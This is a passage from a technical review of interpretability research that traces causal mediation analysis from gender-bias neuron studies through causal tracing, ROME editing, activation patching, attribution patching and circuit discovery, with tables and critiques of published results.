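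Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, combined noise with a regression that separates the two kinds of gender. They used the same crowdworkers' ratings as the 2020 study but kept the two ratings apart:

$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0$$

Here $x_s$ is a word's rating for stereotype and $x_f$ is its rating for factual gender, both from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The coefficients $a_s$ and $a_f$ measure how strongly the prediction depends on each rating, and $b_0$ measures a general tendency to favor "he". In LLaMA 7B, an earlier Meta model, $a_s$ was 0.235, $a_f$ was 0.320 and $b_0$ was 0.072. The regression explained about half of the variation.

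They then added noise to the profession word, restored the output of one MLP layer at a time and refitted the regression for each layer and word position. The fit was best in layers 0 to 5 at the profession word and in layers 18 to 25 at the last word. The later layers seemed to carry less information about factual gender, so they edited MLP layers in that part of the model to remove the stereotype.

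In LLaMA 7B, the edit reduced the stereotype coefficient $a_s$ from 0.235 to −0.005, but it also reduced the factual gender coefficient $a_f$ from 0.320 to 0.038. The milder edits to the 13-, 30- and 65-billion-parameter versions lowered both coefficients too, and $a_s$ fell only slightly more in proportion. Although the regression could distinguish the two signals, editing the weights to remove the stereotypical signal also removed much of the factual one.

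*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, added factual control prompts. It used 219 professions without a factual gender alongside 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". For each edited MLP layer, the researchers identified which directions in the output varied with stereotypical gender and which varied with factual gender. The factual signal was strong and concentrated in a few directions, while the stereotype signal was weak and spread over many. They erased most of the directions linked to the stereotype but kept those dominated by factual gender. In layer 26 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they erased 712 directions and kept 12.

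Across the edited layers, they erased about 99% of the stereotypical signal, measured by covariance, and kept 31% to 46% of the factual signal, so the two signals overlap largely but not completely. The next table shows the effect on predictions for professions not used in the edit. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the factual coefficient by the stereotypical one.

| Model | Edit | $a_s$ | $a_f$ | $a_f / a_s$ |
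|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.33 |
| | without factual controls | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.45 |
| | with factual controls | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 |
| | without factual controls | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 |
| | with factual controls | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
| | without factual controls | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 |
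| | with factual controls | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 |

Limisiewicz and colleagues report that the controls preserved more factual gender information in all three models, but the controls also preserved more of the stereotype. A more selective edit should raise the ratio in the last column. The controls raised it somewhat in Llama 2 13B and hardly at all in Llama 2 7B, and they lowered it in Llama 3 8B. Much of the benefit could therefore come from a weaker edit that preserves more of both.

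## How the method passed to MLP layers and factual recall

Sebastian Gehrmann, Stuart Shieber and Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the 2020 study with four others, soon helped apply mediation analysis to grammar. In 2022 Belinkov and another group adapted it to study where GPT-2 stores facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their version, causal tracing, shifted the focus from single neurons and attention heads to MLP layers.

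### The same procedure applied to grammar

Finlayson and colleagues applied the 2020 design to subject–verb agreement. Their edit, swap-number, turns a singular subject into a plural one or the reverse ("author" to "authors"). The score is the probability of the verb form that is wrong for the original subject, divided by the probability of the right form. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In two of these, the verb directly follows its subject. Two others have adverbs between the subject and the verb ("The father openly and deliberately avoids"), and the last two have another noun there ("The mother behind the cars approves").

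Changing the subject's number also changes which verb form is right. If $G$ is the probability of the right form divided by that of the wrong one, the total effect is therefore

$$\text{TE} = G_{\text{singular}} \times G_{\text{plural}} - 1$$

A model that favoured the right verb 32 to 1 after both subjects would have a total effect of about 1,000. Because both prompts test the same rule, this design doesn't mix stereotype with definition, as changing "nurse" to "man" does.

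When the verb directly followed the subject, the total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. Finlayson and colleagues expected this, because training directly rewards a model for predicting grammatical text. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not have larger effects. Adverbs before the verb raised the total effect, and nouns between the subject and the verb lowered it.

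In GPT-2, neuron effects keep rising to the last layer only when the subject and verb are adjacent, so Finlayson and colleagues infer that the model has two agreement mechanisms. But these effects would differ in the last layers even with one mechanism, because attention heads have to carry information from the subject only when the verb is separated from it.

The same point may explain why XLNet's curves look alike for all the structures. The paper attributes the similarity to XLNet's training on permuted word orders. But XLNet also computes its prediction at the position of the missing word, so information about the subject has to reach that position through attention even when the subject is right next to it.

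Comparing individual neurons gives more direct evidence about what the structures share. Finlayson and colleagues took the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer for each structure and counted how many each pair of structures had in common. In layer 21 of GPT2-medium, structures with similar syntax had more of these neurons in common. They displayed the layer that best matched their expectations, so other layers fit less well.

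They found no consistent pattern for attention heads. If they swapped attention weights, as the 2020 study did, they would have missed any head that attends equally to "author" and "authors" but copies different information from each. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), how far different constructions share attention heads is still largely unexplored.

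### Causal tracing, step by step

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with GPT2-xl and 1,000 prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle".

1. Run the model on the prompt and store the vector at every position and layer. This is the clean run.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. This is the corrupted run.
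3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the vector at one position and layer with its clean value. The model computes everything that follows as usual.
4. Repeat step 3 for every position and layer.

With $P$ as the probability of the correct word, the effects are

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad\qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.5%. The paper gives the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of the lost probability returned when Meng and colleagues restored different parts. The last figure in the table is calculated from their average probabilities.

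| Restored part | Position | Layer at the peak | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, one layer | subject's last token | 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | subject's last token | 17 (middle of the ten) | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | subject's last token | – | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | last word of the prompt | 32 (middle of the ten) | 8.0 points |

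(For the whole vector, the appendix gives an average restored probability of 15.0%, which would make the effect 6.5 points instead of 8.7.)

Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, such as "Needle", recovers nearly half of the total effect. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, but not at this earlier position. At the subject's last token, MLP layers have about four times the effect of attention. At the end of the prompt, attention matters more, and its peak effect is higher than the MLP layers' peak at the subject, so the result doesn't mean that MLP layers matter more than attention for facts in general.

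Meng and colleagues measured the MLP and attention effects by restoring ten layers at a time, because restoring one layer's output had almost no effect. They take this to mean that the model accumulates the information over many layers. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT2-xl, so the evidence points to a broad region rather than a single layer.

They also tested whether the MLP layers are necessary by restoring a vector at the subject's last token while keeping all MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector in a low layer then had little effect, but restoring it in a higher layer still helped recover the prediction. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead produced no such contrast. This suggests that the middle MLP layers add something the prediction needs. The test uses path-specific effects, which Vig and colleagues had recommended as a next step.

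### From a trace to a claim about storage

Meng and colleagues propose that middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and output facts about it, and that attention heads in later layers then copy these facts to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which edits a fact by changing the second matrix of one MLP layer.

ROME treats this matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. The key $k$ is the list of numbers inside the MLP layer at the subject's last token, and $Wk$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. The researchers search for an output $v$ that makes the model complete the prompt with a false answer, for example "Paris", and then change the matrix to

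$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $\hat{W}k = v$, so the layer now outputs $v$ for this subject. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that usually occur in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the effect on other keys small.

On 7,500 false statements, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answers should not change, the correct answer was still the more likely one in GPT2-xl 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning also inserted the new answers, but it lowered the share for related subjects to 40.4%. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and positions, it generalised best at the subject's last token in layer 18, close to the peaks in the causal traces.

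### How causal tracing differs from the 2020 procedure

Meng and colleagues cite the 2020 study as the source of their approach, but they changed most of its details.

| | 2020 study | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the prompt | a different word, such as "man" for "nurse" | random noise on the subject's embeddings |
| Run with the intervention | original prompt | corrupted prompt |
| Source of the inserted value | edited prompt | clean prompt |
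| Mediator | one neuron or one head's attention weights, and groups of these | one position's whole vector, or ten layers of MLP or attention outputs |
| Outcome | ratio of two continuations | probability of the correct word |
| Size of an effect | proportional change | difference in percentage points |

Inserting a value and restoring one are computationally the same operation. In the notation of the four runs, the 2020 study compares $y_{01}$ with $y_{00}$, and causal tracing compares $P_{10}$ with $P_{11}$. The restoration run corresponds to the fourth run, which Vig and colleagues used for the direct effect. The two comparisons can give different results when the mediator interacts with the rest of the model, as the hypothetical neuron did in the nurse example.

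The effect of copying a value depends more on the state of the rest of the model than on the direction of the copy. When a researcher inserts one value from "man" into the "nurse" prompt, all the other components keep their values from "nurse", which make "she" more likely. After noise is added to "Space Needle", few components still make "Seattle" more likely, and none favour a particular alternative. The other components therefore counteract a restored value less consistently.

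The two studies also differ in the size of the mediator. A neuron in the 2020 study is one of the 1,600 numbers in a GPT2-xl vector, while causal tracing restores all 1,600 at once, or the outputs of ten layers. The small effect of a neuron is therefore compatible with the large effect of a vector.

### What the 2020 study anticipated

The 2020 study already used the basic procedure of copying internal values between runs and measuring the prediction. It also intervened at the word whose associations it was testing and found a small rise in neuron effects in the middle layers.

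In the gender bias study, the strongest neurons were in the embedding and the first layer, and the results did not single out the middle layers as the main site. This differs from the middle-layer peak in causal tracing partly because of the prompts. "Nurse" is a single token, so replacing its embedding reproduces the whole effect. In causal tracing, restoring the embedding of "Needle" in "Space Needle" leaves the noise on "Space", and clean information about "Space" can reach "Needle" only through attention in the layers that follow. A single-token subject, like "nurse", would give an indirect effect equal to the total effect at layer 0. The middle-layer peak therefore depends on names with several tokens, whose parts the model has to combine before it can recall anything.

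Early layers may also show large effects for reasons unrelated to gender. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) disregard large effects in the first three layers of GPT2-xl because the first MLP layer strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task.

The 2020 study could not have found that MLP layers matter more than attention at the subject, because it never compared the two on the same prompts. It also made no claim about where GPT-2 stores information. However, the late-layer heads that Chintam and colleagues later found on the Professions dataset fit the account by Meng and colleagues, in which attention near the end of the model collects what MLP layers added earlier.

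### Noise or a different word

The results of causal tracing depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT2-xl, and restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with replacement. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

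On some arithmetic tasks in the language model GPT-J, replacing words gave a stronger concentration in MLP layers than adding noise did. Zhang and Nanda therefore don't claim that the results from noise are illusory.

The choice between noise and replacement also changes which attention heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT2-small on prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", for which earlier research had identified a circuit of heads that produces "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, noise and replacement detected different sets of six heads, out of 13 in the classes they examined.

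Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur on real text and breaks its usual mechanisms. For example, head 0-10 normally helps by detecting that "John" has occurred twice, but under noise it appeared to make the prediction worse. Its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, perhaps because the head is in the first layer and receives the noisy embedding directly. They call this evidence tentative, but it gives a reason to prefer word swaps like those in the 2020 study.

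The choice of metric also matters. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between two words' scores before the softmax (the logit difference). For "he" and "she", this is the logarithm of the 2020 bias score for a female-typed profession. They recommend it because measuring only the probability of the correct word can miss components that lower it. In the causal traces by Meng and colleagues, that probability averages 8.5% after the input is corrupted, so restoring a harmful component can lower it by at most 8.5 percentage points on average, while restoring a helpful one can raise it by much more.

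Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring several MLP layers together gives a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. The middle layers therefore stand out in the 2022 results partly because Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at once. They had checked their results with other kinds of noise and found similar patterns, but those checks didn't include replacing the subject with another real one.

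### Does a trace show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the strength of the causal-tracing effect in a layer doesn't predict how well an edit to that layer works. They therefore questioned whether successful edits in the middle layers confirmed that causal tracing had found where GPT-2 stores facts.

They explain that earlier papers usually edited the component they had located and checked whether the behaviour changed. A change in behaviour doesn't show that stronger localisation leads to better edits, that the edit has to be in that component, or that no other component would work better. To establish any of this, researchers also have to edit components other than the one they located.

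The finding by Meng and colleagues that edits work best near the peak of the average trace is compatible with this. Middle layers might be easier to edit for every fact, for reasons unrelated to where the model recalls it. The average trace and average edit success could then peak in the same layers, even if the trace for a particular fact didn't help in choosing which layer to edit.

The residual stream may explain why editing can work in other layers. An MLP layer's output stays in the vector at the subject unless later layers cancel it, and later attention heads can copy it. An edit that adds "Paris" strongly enough in one layer may therefore override "Seattle" from another. The edit shows that the layer can influence the answer, but not that the model stored the original answer there.

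Researchers have continued to use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which describes causal tracing as essentially causal mediation analysis, applied it to a two-layer toy model. The first MLP layer scored higher than the second, so the researchers edited the first. This agrees with the GPT-2 results, but it is weak evidence that early and middle layers play the same role in other models, because the toy model had only two layers.

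The same caution applies to gender bias, as the small changes that Chintam and colleagues achieved on Professions by retraining heads suggest.

### Replacing millions of runs with gradients

The gradient estimates that Chandna and colleagues and Veloso and Schütze used for edges also work for single neurons, which goes some way to meet the NeurIPS reviewer's worry about the cost of the 2020 method. This approach is called attribution patching. A gradient measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in an internal value. If a neuron has the value $z$ on "nurse" and $z'$ on "man", and $L$ is the logarithm of the bias score, the approximation is

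$$L(z') - L(z) \approx (z' - z)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

Suppose the neuron's value is 0.2 on "nurse" and 1.2 on "man", and the gradient is 0.03. The estimated change in the logarithm of the bias score is then 0.03, a rise of about 3% in the score. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the model's neurons. GPT2-small has 9,984 neurons at the profession word, and testing each one separately on the 2,873 Professions prompts would take about 29 million passes. The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, or 8,619 in total.

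The estimate can be poor because a swap isn't a small change. If the score hardly responds near $z$ but rises steeply before $z'$, the gradient at $z$ is close to zero and the method misses the neuron. Averaging the gradient over several steps, as Veloso and Schütze did, reduces this error. For edges, the averaged version is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, describe how EAP-IG reduces the computation needed to score edges. Testing an edge by patching takes two forward passes, and GPT2-small has 32,491 edges. EAP-IG takes a fixed number of passes however many edges there are. But they also point out that the effect of two edges together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The reviewer had been especially concerned about such interactions, and scoring each component with less computation doesn't measure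 them.

Learning a mask for all components together accounts for some of their interactions. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained masks on whole blocks, attention heads and neurons together, mixing the values from two prompts much as DiffMask+ does. One of their tasks was to continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

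In GPT-2, their circuit left out 77.8% of the heads, 75.0% of the MLP blocks and 91.1% of the neurons in the first part of the MLP layers. It still chose the pronoun that fits the name 98.4% of the time. This supports the idea that a small part of GPT-2 is enough for a pronoun task. But the task tests associations between names and pronouns, so the circuit may not be the one that produces stereotypes about nurses.

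### Circuits for single prompts

The 2020 study averaged each component's effect over many prompts. Wu and Barez instead look for the circuit behind the model's answer to one prompt. Their method writes paraphrases of the prompt, uses EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version, and keeps the circuit that best matches the full model on the original. To measure the match they use

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

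where $L$ is the model's performance on the original prompt, the circuit's performance on the same prompt, or the model's performance on a corrupted version. NDF stands for normalised deviation faithfulness. It is 1 when the circuit performs exactly like the model, and 0 when its performance is at least as far away as that on the corrupted prompt.

Wu and Barez tested the approach on GPT2-small with gender-bias prompts from the 2020 study. Only 50 of 986 prompts had a gap of more than 0.5 between the probabilities of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical gender. For each of the 50, they made nine paraphrases and found ten circuits. They kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8.

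They then used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's internal vectors into features that are easier to interpret. Setting the gender-related features to zero reduced the bias by 0.810 on the logit scale in the best circuit and by 0.234 in the worst circuit for the same prompt. The reduction per feature was about five times as large for the best circuits, so the gap doesn't come merely from switching off more features.

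Wu and Barez conclude that a more faithful circuit is a better guide to changing the model. The comparison supports this for circuits of the same prompt, but the effect was modest. Intervening on the best circuits reduced the average gap between "he" and "she" by 0.063 from 0.542, or about 12%. Features related to gender may also encode ordinary knowledge of gender, as the neurons in *GKnow* did.

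This result is more encouraging than the one by Hase and colleagues, but Wu and Barez switched off features during a run of the model, while Hase and colleagues studied permanent changes to its weights. A circuit could be a good guide to switching off features and still be a poor guide to changing weights.

### From one experiment to a framework

Mediation analysis has also become a way to organise interpretability research. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Aaron Mueller, Belinkov and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2026. It compares interpretability methods by their choice of mediator, treating neurons, heads and MLP outputs as alternatives.

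In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise more than 200 papers around finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and then changing them. Causal attribution is one of their six families of methods for finding those parts, and fairness and bias are among the applications. They also point out that the additive residual stream makes language models well suited to mediation analysis, because researchers can divide a prediction into contributions from different components.

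Researchers have extended mediation analysis to vision-language models. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the WinoBias team) asked models questions such as whether a photo contains a male nurse, then changed the gender in the question and measured the probability of "yes". To find each layer's indirect effect, they blended its activations from the two versions of the question. Layers that process language had the largest effects in most of the models.

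Some of the published figures are hard to interpret. In LLaVA-1.5, one of the models, the vision layers process the photo without access to the question, so changing "male" to "female" in the question should leave their activations unchanged and give an indirect effect of zero. Yet the reported effects for these layers are about a third of the total effect in the smaller version of the model.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether layers with large indirect effects are good places to reduce bias. They weakened the MLP weights in six layers of LLaVA-1.5, one layer at a time. Language layer 16 had the second-largest indirect effect, but weakening it changed the bias score by only 0.003. The first vision layer had about half the indirect effect of language layer 31, yet weakening either one changed the score by almost the same amount (0.183 and 0.182).

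Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between indirect effects and changes in bias. Their published values for the six layers give a correlation of about −0.18 if only the magnitudes of the indirect effects are used. Six layers are too few for a reliable correlation. Zhao and colleagues also warn that weakening the vision layers may have damaged the model's ability to process the photo instead of reducing its bias.
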